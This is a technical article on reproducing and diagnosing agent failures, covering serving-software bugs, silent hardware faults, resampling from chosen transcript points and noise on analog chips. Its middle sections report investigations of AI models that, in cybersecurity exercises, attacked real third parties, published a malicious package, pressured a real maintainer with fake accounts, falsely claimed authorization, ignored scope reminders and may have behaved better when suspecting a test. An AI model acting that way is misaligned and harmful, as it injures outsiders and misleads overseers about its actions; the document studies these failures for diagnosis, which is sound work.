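The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. Its designers accepted some mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. But at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

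This fault could remove a token that was much more probable than any other, whereas an ordinary rounding difference matters only in a near-tie. Suppose the model gave "2025" (the old backup) a probability of 95% and "2026" (the current one) most of the rest. If the software dropped "2025", the agent would almost certainly delete the current backup.

Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation, which slowed the servers less than it once had, and moved some other operations to FP32.

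### Why the fault was hard to reproduce

With the same prompt, approximate top-k could fail on one request and work on the next. Whether it failed depended on factors such as which operations ran before and after the top-k operation and whether debugging tools were on. This is probably because compilers optimize neighboring operations together, so adding an instruction to print a number can change the compiled program.

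Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, and user reports about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with it. Its engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but they removed the new code there too as a precaution. They eventually isolated the problem in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on CPUs.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers couldn't examine some of the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic's standard tests also didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

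OpenAI ran a similar investigation the following month, after users complained that its coding agent had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug made some answers change language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse in tests, and OpenAI stopped using it.

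The team also compared the raw tokens that different versions of OpenAI's interface had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions, but these did not affect the model's performance.

### When the agent's software gives the model the wrong text

An agent's software can send the wrong prompt even when the model and its servers work correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but no longer had its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls, and users found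 it forgetful and repetitive.

Anthropic's engineers also had trouble reproducing the bug. An internal experiment with message queues made it harder, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

### Silent hardware errors

A defective chip can also produce wrong numbers while the software works correctly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as incorrect results from faulty hardware that gives no sign of the fault. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and warns that such errors can affect language model outputs for thousands of users. A fault may appear only with certain data, at certain temperatures or after months of use, so engineers can't reliably reproduce it.

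The most detailed measurements come from training rather than serving. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They removed every source of software variation and replayed the work that had prompted suspicion. Some GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, while the lowest rate was one in 100 million. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs.

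In one case, engineers restarted a training job ten times from the same saved state. The model's error jumped suddenly in the first two runs. The next two ran normally, but several later runs failed again, at different points from the earlier failures. If the engineers had stopped after the third run, they might have concluded that the problem had gone away. Inspecting the computation could also hide the fault, since two of the defective GPUs made fewer errors when Zheng and colleagues added code to check intermediate results.

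The number format also affects whether a faulty GPU makes errors. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that made mistakes in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in the 16-bit formats on their tensor cores, but three gave wrong results in FP32 on their ordinary cores. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse relies on FP32 arithmetic on ordinary cores, so on one of these three GPUs, a rerun with ReproFuse could contain an error that the original 16-bit run did not.

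Hardware is still an unlikely explanation for any one failure. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or about one per 2 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would average one incident about every 28 years. The count includes only errors the monitoring software caught, and the rate may be different in serving. But several unexplained failures on the same machine are a good reason to test its chips.

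### Comparing two stacks

An engineer can begin to separate these causes by running the failed request, with the same weights and input tokens, on two stacks, each a complete set of software and hardware. One is the original stack with its recorded settings restored. The other is a reference stack she trusts, such as Transformers running on a machine with no known faults.

| Original stack | Reference stack | What this suggests |
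|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | A fault in the serving software or the chip |
| Fails | Fails | A fault in the model or its prompt |
| Works | Works | An unlucky draw, or a condition missing from the record |
| Works | Fails | A fault in the reference, or a mistake the model makes only sometimes |

If only the original stack fails, as with Gemma 3's $100 answer, the investigator can run the original software on another chip of the same type. If the failure stops, the first chip may be defective. If it continues, the software is the more likely cause, but a near-tie between two tokens could produce the same result without any fault.

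Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, separates faults from rounding by comparing the intermediate numbers as well as the text. For each component of the model, it calculates an error ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

X_T is the component's output on the suspect stack, X_R is its output on the reference stack at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference output in FP32. The double bars measure the overall size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures the error that low precision causes by itself. The ratio is near 1 if the suspect stack has about the same error, and near 10 if its error is ten times as large.

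In tests, correct components had ratios well below 1.5, while faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to 1,093. A fault also disturbs the components after it, so Ekka looks for the earliest point where the ratio rises and stays high. On 17 known bugs, Ekka ranked the faulty component among its top three candidates 80% of the time in a single attempt, at about $30 per case. Ekka also found the causes of four new bugs, which the developers of vLLM and SGLang confirmed.

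If both stacks fail, the engineer has good reason to suspect the model, but she should first check the prompts it was given. The Claude Code bug would have made the model seem forgetful on any stack, because the recorded prompts already lacked the earlier reasoning. Both stacks could also share a damaged copy of the weights or faulty code.

If both stacks work, the failure may have depended on something she didn't restore. For example, the request may have gone to a misconfigured server or run on a defective GPU, or the serving software may have a fault that appears only at a batch size she didn't record. A log of which machine handled each request would let her rerun the request on the same machine.

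If the original stack works and the reference implementation fails, the investigator should check the reference implementation for mistakes. If she finds none, the weights themselves can probably produce the failure, and it may be by chance that the original stack didn't produce it this time.

None of these results is conclusive after one run on each stack. Suppose both stacks work perfectly, and the model itself makes the mistake half the time when it samples at random. A single run on each is then equally likely to produce any of the four combinations of success and failure, so the engineer has to compare failure rates over many runs. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but an intermittent fault may still not occur in a given run.

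She can learn more from the original failure by having the reference stack calculate the probability of each token in the failed answer, much as Karvonen and colleagues did to check providers. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer would have a probability close to zero, which is strong evidence against the original stack. The result is less clear when the software has dropped the most probable token, because the token that replaced it may also be plausible. If the reference stack gives "2026" a probability of 5%, the agent may have deleted the wrong backup because of a software fault or an unlucky draw.

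## Finding the cause by rerunning from a chosen point

If the agent deletes backup-2026 on every stack the engineer trusts, and its prompt was intact, the serving software and the chip are unlikely causes. She then has to look at the model and the text it was reading. She can restart the model from any step, change one thing, such as a file name or a sentence in the request, and see whether it still deletes the wrong file. She can also interrupt the run to ask the model a question, examine its internal numbers, or swap in a newer model.

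Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) uses all of these methods. It covers four incidents in which a Claude model, during a cybersecurity exercise, had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's computers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the models broke into real third parties' systems.

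In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the reason for the attack, then tested that explanation by rerunning parts of the transcript.

### Changing the evidence

The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. They showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet only about 1% of the time. The weights and the evidence were the same in both cases, so the difference came mainly from the surrounding text.

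They then restarted the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. At each point they changed or added a tool result to hint that the system was real or simulated, for example with a genuine or fake security certificate. The model then continued for five turns.

In reruns from action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time without hints that the system was real, and 88% of the time with them. The hints hardly changed its actions. It went outside its assigned environment in about 45% of reruns from action 67, regardless of the hints, and in 74% to 89% of reruns from action 58. There could be a modest effect within that range, but not one as large as the change in what the model wrote.

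A more explicit edit did change its actions. The investigators added one line to a tool result, stating that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then pursued the original upload in 0% of reruns, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It seems to have avoided targets it accepted as real but continued when it was unsure. However, the added line may have worked as a warning rather than as evidence that the server was real, and these reruns can't show which.

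The same kind of experiment found a different cause in another incident. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company as real, so a mistaken belief in a simulation couldn't explain the attack. These are the results of rerunning it with different edits:

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns with any action against the company | Reruns that went beyond reading data |
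|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A firm note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed that it had permission. Reading the two transcripts would suggest this difference, but the edits tested it.

### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic also suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the investigators inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's turns came between the message and the point where it resumed.

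Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped in the reruns. When the reminder was the most recent message, it stopped in 90% of them. That rate fell to 55% with one turn in between, 45% with two, and 40% with three.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. Editing the transcript may also have contributed. The turns after the reminder appear to come from the original transcript, which had no reminder, so the edited version shows the model reading the instruction and ignoring it. A model that continues text consistently with earlier turns may then ignore the instruction again.

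An engineer should test a new instruction where it will appear in use. If she plans to put a rule at the start of a long session but tests it just before the harmful step, she will probably overestimate how well it works.

### A run that ended well by luck

In another of these incidents, the research model stopped its attack after identifying a real company. It had lost access to its assigned target, which had shut down automatically, and had broken into neighboring systems while looking for it. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it recognized the company's name, letting it take up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. An exact replay would have repeated the original random draws, so the model would have stopped every time, and only resampling could show how typical that outcome was.

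When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictional one, or made other details look fake, the rate at which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to 0%. They also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stopped in every rerun when those words called the situation real, and in none when they called it simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, so writing any opening seems to change the model's behavior. The other two openings should therefore be compared with the neutral one, not with the original 5.5%.

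An outcome this rare is easy to miss. Ten independent reruns have only a 43% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43). A 95% chance takes about 53:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.945} \approx 53$$

The 5.5% also covers only ten actions, so it doesn't show how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 530 about 95%. But if continuing once makes it likely to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

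The investigators also changed this model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model then quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This suggests that changing the instructions is a simple repair. The original transcript could not have shown this because the model did not have that option.

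### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) describes a gap between when an agent decides on a harmful action and when it carries it out. The PyPI case is an extreme example. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 67 and published the package at around action 1,400. An engineer who looked only at the upload would miss the decision, which came more than 1,300 actions earlier.

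Resampling offers a way to find the decision. Let r_k be the share of reruns that end in the failure when the engineer keeps the first k steps of the transcript and runs the rest live. The contribution of step k is then

$$\Delta_k = r_k - r_{k-1}$$

Suppose the agent deletes the wrong backup in 4% of reruns that start from the user's request, 6% that start just after the folder listing, and 97% that start just after it has written a plan. The folder listing raises the risk by 2 percentage points and the plan raises it by 91. The delete command adds the last 3, because the failure is certain once the agent has issued it. These contributions add up to 96 points, the difference between the 4% risk at the start and 100% at the failure.

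If the risk rises sharply after one of the model's outputs, the engineer can look at how the model chose that output. If it rises after a tool result, she can edit the result to find which part matters. The figures show where the risk changes but don't explain why. For example, a bad plan can determine the outcome even though an ambiguous sentence in the original request caused the model to write that plan.

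The number of reruns depends on how many points she tests. With 100 reruns from each point, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing all of Mythos 5's roughly 1,900 actions would then take about 190,000 reruns. If the risk rises mostly at one step, she can test the middle of the transcript, discard the half without the rise and repeat, which takes about 11 points and 1,100 reruns. This search can mislead her if the risk rises and falls several times.

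### Asking the model and reading its activations

Questioning a model takes fewer resources than rerunning it, but the answers depend on how investigators question it. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. Opus 4.7 initially claimed to have authorization in 75% of samples, but when investigators asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. These answers show what the model can recognize when someone points it out, which may be very different from what guided its actions.

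Investigators who have the weights can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Nobody has to save these during the original run, because running the transcript through the same weights reproduces them, apart from rounding differences.

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into a written description. The model's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt. Anthropic also used a second tool and found slightly more signs of words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", where the reasoning called the environment simulated than in comparable text. Because the first tool can invent details and the second scores only single words, Anthropic considers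 this weak evidence that the model's statements left something out.

### Putting another model in its place

Reruns can also test whether a company's newer models would make the same mistake. Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript at action 67 and had other models continue it for a single turn. Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of reruns, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Claude Opus 5.

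The ranking changed with the transcript. At a similar point in the research model's run, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% of reruns, while Opus 5 almost never did. The newer models were also continuing another model's work, which they might not have produced themselves, and with only one turn they had little time to go wrong.

Anthropic therefore also ran the models from the beginning in simulated exercises that had no solution within the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Opus 5's perfect result at action 67 was a good sign about that decision but poorly predicted its behavior over a whole task.

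### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

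The 43 runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The nine failures, about 21% of the runs, therefore can't be treated as the failure rate of independent runs. Replays from a fixed point avoid this problem, because no rerun can affect another.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced its replays of the most serious run in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the method and results. The researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, using the kind of summary that agent software substitutes for a long conversation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as statements that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They did 25 reruns of up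 to 50 turns at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model direct questions at the same points. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 reruns. When they added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited the attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25.

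The mismatch between answers and actions also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently continued in situations where they answered that continuing would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models still showed a clear gap.

They also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the reruns with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated. An automated grader found that the new tool results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a link in only one. The model's answers therefore moved away from the evidence, as they had in the PyPI incident.

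The original summary called some of the real people "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording in all their reruns, so their results don't show how much that wording contributed to the original attack.

Anthropic ran its own replays of this incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of reruns. When the investigators edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of reruns from the same kind of starting point.

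These figures help explain why AISI's 16 clarifications had so little effect. AISI restarted the model from a point where it had already posted a deceptive message to the project. The same clarifications might have worked much better a few steps earlier.

This also limits what any late restart can show. The model inherits the misbehavior in the transcript, so a high attack rate may partly reflect its tendency to continue what is already there. Restarting earlier reduces this effect, but fewer reruns will reach the situation the investigator wants to study.

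### Simulated tools and automated graders

Investigators can't let a model resume an attack on a real person, so in these multi-step reruns another model made up the tool results. The first risk is that the model being tested notices they are fake. AISI also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios similar to the July incident, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. If a model attacks after concluding that nothing is real, its behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target.

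A model may also behave better because it suspects its conduct is being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models suspecting a test more often.

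The rates also depend on how investigators build the test. Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, while its rate of severely harmful actions was 33% in Anthropic's simulated exercises. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its simulator tried to provoke bad behavior. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

Both groups had thousands of reruns to classify, so they used language models as graders. AISI used Opus 5 to simulate the tools and grade the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the models it tested. Anthropic read flagged outputs but could not check every classification, and is most confident in comparisons between conditions. A grader that misses a fifth of attacks will probably miss about a fifth in both the edited and unedited runs, so the difference between them will still be visible.

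Grading errors matter more when the event being measured is rare. If a grader wrongly recorded a stop in 2% of the runs that continued, a measured rate of 5.5% would mean a true rate of about 3.6%. For the research model, the 0% results for the fake company name and the simulated opening are somewhat reassuring, because a grader that often made this mistake would probably have recorded some stops there too.

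### Telling a repair from a lucky draw

After finding a likely cause, the engineer changes the prompt or the agent's software and runs the task again. If the failure doesn't recur, the change may have fixed it, or the model may have sampled different tokens.

In *Repair or Resample?*, the original failure did not recur in about 19% of partial replays, although nobody had repaired anything. If an engineer made a useless change to each of these agents and reran each one once, luck alone would make the change appear to work about one time in five.

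Avoiding the original failure is also much easier than completing the task. Restarts led to a completed task in at most 6.90% of cases within three tries. A method presented as repairing agents in three tries should therefore complete the task in clearly more of the same cases. A fair test gives the unrepaired agent as many tries as the repaired one, from the same starting point.

A run of successes also has a limited meaning. If the failure still has probability *p*, the chance that it doesn't appear in *n* independent reruns is (1 − *p*)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures:

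$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean reruns show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%, and three hundred show that it is below about 1%. The rule also applies when a good outcome never appears. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 of AISI's reruns, so it could still stop up to about 11% of the time under those conditions. This is consistent with the 2% and 5% that Anthropic measured.

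The number of reruns she needs depends on how common the failure was. If the agent originally picked the wrong backup in 70% of reruns, ten reruns without that mistake after a change are very strong evidence that the change helped. If the agent picked the wrong backup in only 0.3% of reruns, she would see no failures in 100 reruns about 74% of the time even if the change did nothing. She would need about 1,000 reruns without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than before, and more to show that it has fallen.

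The bound applies only to the situation she reruns. A thousand reruns of one transcript can give her a precise rate for it but tell her little about what happens when a user words the request differently. After the first few hundred reruns, she would usually learn more by trying other requests.

### Does deterministic inference hide risks?

The reruns also have to differ from one another. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, 300 reruns of the same prompt would all produce the same text, so they would count as one trial under the rule of three.

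*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, raises the related objection that deterministic inference hides risky variation. A test that shows only one of a model's possible answers can miss a rare but dangerous one, so the model might look safe in a company's tests and then do harm when users sample its answers at random.

The objection is right about greedy decoding and about testing with a single seed. If a model has a 0.5% chance of deleting the wrong backup, and the error depends on one token, greedy decoding will delete the right one every time as long as the right token is the most probable, so an engineer who relied on that test would never see the failure.

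But she can use many seeds even when the computation is repeatable. In SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, she can run the same prompt with 1,000 different seeds. On average, five of these runs would delete the wrong backup, the same number as with ordinary random sampling. She could then repeat any failed run exactly, using its seed, and look for the step where it went wrong.

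## Why analog hardware does not repeat itself exactly

Rerunning a failure from its seed works only if the chip turns the same inputs into the same bits every time. Digital chips such as GPUs do this as long as the software fixes the order of the calculations. Analog chips don't, because they represent numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages and currents, that are never perfectly steady.

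Analog chips interest engineers because they could run language models on much less electricity. A GPU spends a lot of energy moving weights from memory to its cores. An analog in-memory chip avoids this by doing the multiplication inside the memory. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, cite an estimate that some designs could run mixture-of-experts models on as little as a thousandth of the energy a GPU needs.

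### Multiplying with currents

The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory device, meaning how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so applying an input as a voltage multiplies the input by the weight.

The devices form a grid. The inputs arrive as voltages along the rows, and each column has a wire that collects the currents from all its devices. By Kirchhoff's current law, these currents add up, so the total in column *j* is

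$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

where V_i is the voltage on row *i* and G_ij is the conductance of the device where row *i* meets column *j*. For example, 0.1 volts across 20 microsiemens gives 2 microamps, and 0.2 volts across 5 microsiemens gives 1 microamp, so the column carries 3 microamps. All the columns work at once, and a single step multiplies a list of inputs by a whole matrix.

A conductance can't be negative, so chips represent a signed weight by the difference between the conductances of two or more devices. Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages and the column currents back into digital numbers, often of 8 bits. In the designs researchers have tested with large language models, only the multiplications by weights are analog. Digital circuits do the rest, including attention.

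### Noise, mismatch and drift

Three physical effects make the column current differ from the exact answer. Noise is random variation from run to run. Mismatch is a fixed difference between devices that should be identical. Drift is a gradual change in a device over time.

*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) gives an example of noise on a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, a research chip whose circuits imitate biological neurons. A neuron circuit sent its output pulses at different times in two trials with the same input and settings, and no change to the chip in between.

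Mismatch comes partly from manufacturing, and calibration can correct some of it. Writing the weights adds another fixed error. The chip applies repeated pulses to move each device toward its target conductance and stops when the conductance is close enough. The remaining error stays until someone rewrites the weights. In the 64-core chip whose measurements Büchel and colleagues used, this programming error was larger than the other errors in the weights.

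An engineer who reruns a failure on the same analog chip works with the same mismatch. If she moves to another chip, or if the operator has rewritten the weights, she gets different errors. The operator should therefore record which devices held which weights. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye et al., 2026) describes a cluster of 16 analog chips whose software already keeps such a record because it has to move weights away from defective columns.

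Drift is best known in phase-change memory, which stores a value in the proportion of a material that is glassy rather than crystalline. The material settles after programming, and its conductance falls. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) gives the usual formula:

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

G(t_0) is the conductance at a reference time t_0 after programming, often 20 seconds, and ν is the drift exponent. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured median exponent of 0.006 for a new type of device. A device with this exponent would lose 4.9% of its conductance by the end of the first day and 2% of the remainder by day 30. With an exponent of 0.06, it would lose 39% on the first day.

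The drift exponent varies from device to device and with the stored value, so multiplying all the results by one number corrects the drift only partly. An engineer who investigates a failure a month later is therefore working with slightly different weights.

### Thermal noise and shot noise

Some noise follows directly from basic physics. Heat keeps the electrons in a conductor moving at random, which produces a fluctuating voltage across any resistor. Its mean square value is

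$$\overline{v^2} = 4kTRB$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the resistance and *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the circuit lets through. For a resistance of 20,000 ohms at room temperature and a bandwidth of 100 megahertz, the typical fluctuation is 0.18 millivolts, about 0.2% of a 0.1-volt signal.

Shot noise arises because electric charge comes in separate electrons. When they cross a barrier inside a transistor at independent, random moments, the current fluctuates with a mean square value of

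$$\overline{i^2} = 2qIB$$

where *q* is the charge of an electron (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) and *I* is the average current. A current of 5 microamps with the same bandwidth would fluctuate by about 0.25%.

Designers can reduce both kinds of noise, but with trade-offs. Halving the thermal noise voltage requires cooling the chip from 300 to 75 kelvin or cutting the bandwidth to a quarter, which makes each reading take about four times as long. Thermal noise would disappear only at absolute zero, and shot noise would disappear only if no current flowed.

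Real chips also have other sources of noise. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) mentions interference from neighboring circuits. Phase-change devices have 1/f noise, which is stronger at lower frequencies, so taking a longer reading reduces it less than it reduces thermal noise. According to *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023), this noise also grows slowly after the device is programmed.

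### Measurements on real chips

In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate noise from fixed errors on the BrainScaleS-2 chip. They ran 100 matrix multiplications and compared the results with exact calculations. For each output circuit, they treated the average error as fixed and the scatter around it as noise. The scatter was larger in many circuits, but the fixed error was much larger in some. Because every run used new random inputs and weights, the scatter may include some errors that would recur if the chip repeated the same calculation.

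They then heated the chip from about 40°C to 90°C with a heat gun. The errors grew relative to the signal, mainly because the fixed errors shifted by amounts and in directions that varied from circuit to circuit. An engineer would need to know the chip's temperature to reproduce even the repeatable part of an analog calculation.

Most published error figures for analog chips combine all the sources of error. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical error of 4.1% of the largest expected output for a new flash-memory chip from IBM and Micron. It lists errors from 2.7% to about 7.4% for three earlier chips, although the error depends on the test data. The new chip was about as precise as a digital one with weights of 3 to 4 bits. Syed and colleagues achieved more than 5 bits, but on a test array of only 80 devices.

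Small language models can work well on such hardware. Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, stored the 7.1 million weights of ALBERT, a small model for language-understanding tasks, in 28.3 million phase-change devices. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Drift lowered its accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%.

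Larger models that write out their reasoning can lose much more. This table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

| Model | Without analog errors | With analog errors | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 74.8% | 51.2% | 16-chip flash cluster |
| LLaDA-8B | 70.2% | 62.8% | 16-chip flash cluster |
| Phi-3-mini | 79.9% | 58.5% | Simulated phase-change chip |
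| Phi-3-mini, trained for noise | 76.2% | 71.4% | Simulated phase-change chip |

The first two rows come from Feng and colleagues, who ran the multiplications by weights on the analog chips and everything else digitally. They say Llama loses more because it generates one token at a time and cannot revise an early error. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which can fill in tokens in any order and leave the uncertain ones until it has more context. Feng and colleagues treat the chips' errors as fixed throughout a run, so these losses mainly reflect mismatch rather than noise.

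The last two rows come from Büchel and colleagues, who simulated ten sets of programming errors, much like loading the same model onto ten chips. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts, but with the simulated errors it refused an average of 73%, with a standard deviation of almost 7 points. One chip might therefore comply with a request that another chip holding the same model refuses, and an engineer who investigated on the second chip might never see the failure.

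All these studies measured accuracy, which doesn't show how often the same analog chip would write the same text twice.

### Why digital circuits escape

The voltages in a digital circuit are noisy too, but the circuit uses only two levels. Suppose 0 volts stands for 0 and 0.8 volts stands for 1. Each logic gate treats any input below 0.4 volts as a 0 and any input above that as a 1, then outputs a new voltage at one of the two levels. An input of 0.03 volts has the same effect as an input of exactly 0, so the noise doesn't pass to the next gate.

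An error occurs only if the noise pushes a signal past the midpoint. If the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.04 volts, the midpoint is ten standard deviations away and the chance of an error is about 10⁻²³. A chip that made 10¹⁹ such decisions per second would still make an error every few hours. Widening the margin to twelve standard deviations would reduce the error rate to about one in two million years. Defective hardware is a much more likely cause of wrong results.

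An analog circuit can't restore its signals in this way because every voltage in its range is a valid value. If a wire carries 0.503 volts, the circuit can't detect whether the correct value was 0.503 or 0.500. Narayanan and colleagues' chip sets each device to approximately one of 16 conductances, but it adds up the currents without first correcting them to the nearest level, so the total can take any value. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes exact, noise-free analog values as an unphysical idealization.

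### Reading the same value twice

The converter at the end of each column removes some noise because it rounds the current to the nearest of a limited number of steps. Two slightly different currents usually give the same digital number, but not if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between steps.

Let *D* be the size of a step and *s* the standard deviation of the noise, with *s* much smaller than *D*. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within a step. If the noise in two readings is n₁ and n₂, the chance that a boundary lies between them is |n₁ − n₂|/D. For independent Gaussian noise, the average distance between the two readings is 2s/√π, so the chance that they give different numbers is

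$$P = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{s}{D} \approx 1.13\,\frac{s}{D}$$

If the noise is a tenth of a step, two readings differ about 11% of the time. Llama-3 8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers inside the model, so a single multiplication can easily produce 4,096 outputs. The chance that all of them match in a second run is

$$(1-0.113)^{4096} \approx 10^{-213}$$

To have an even chance of a full match, the noise would have to be about 0.00015 of a step.

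This model is idealized because, in a real chip, some noise affects many columns together and some values may lie safely in the middle of a step. But the result doesn't depend much on these details. If only 410 of the outputs were at risk, the chance of a full match would still be about 10⁻²¹.

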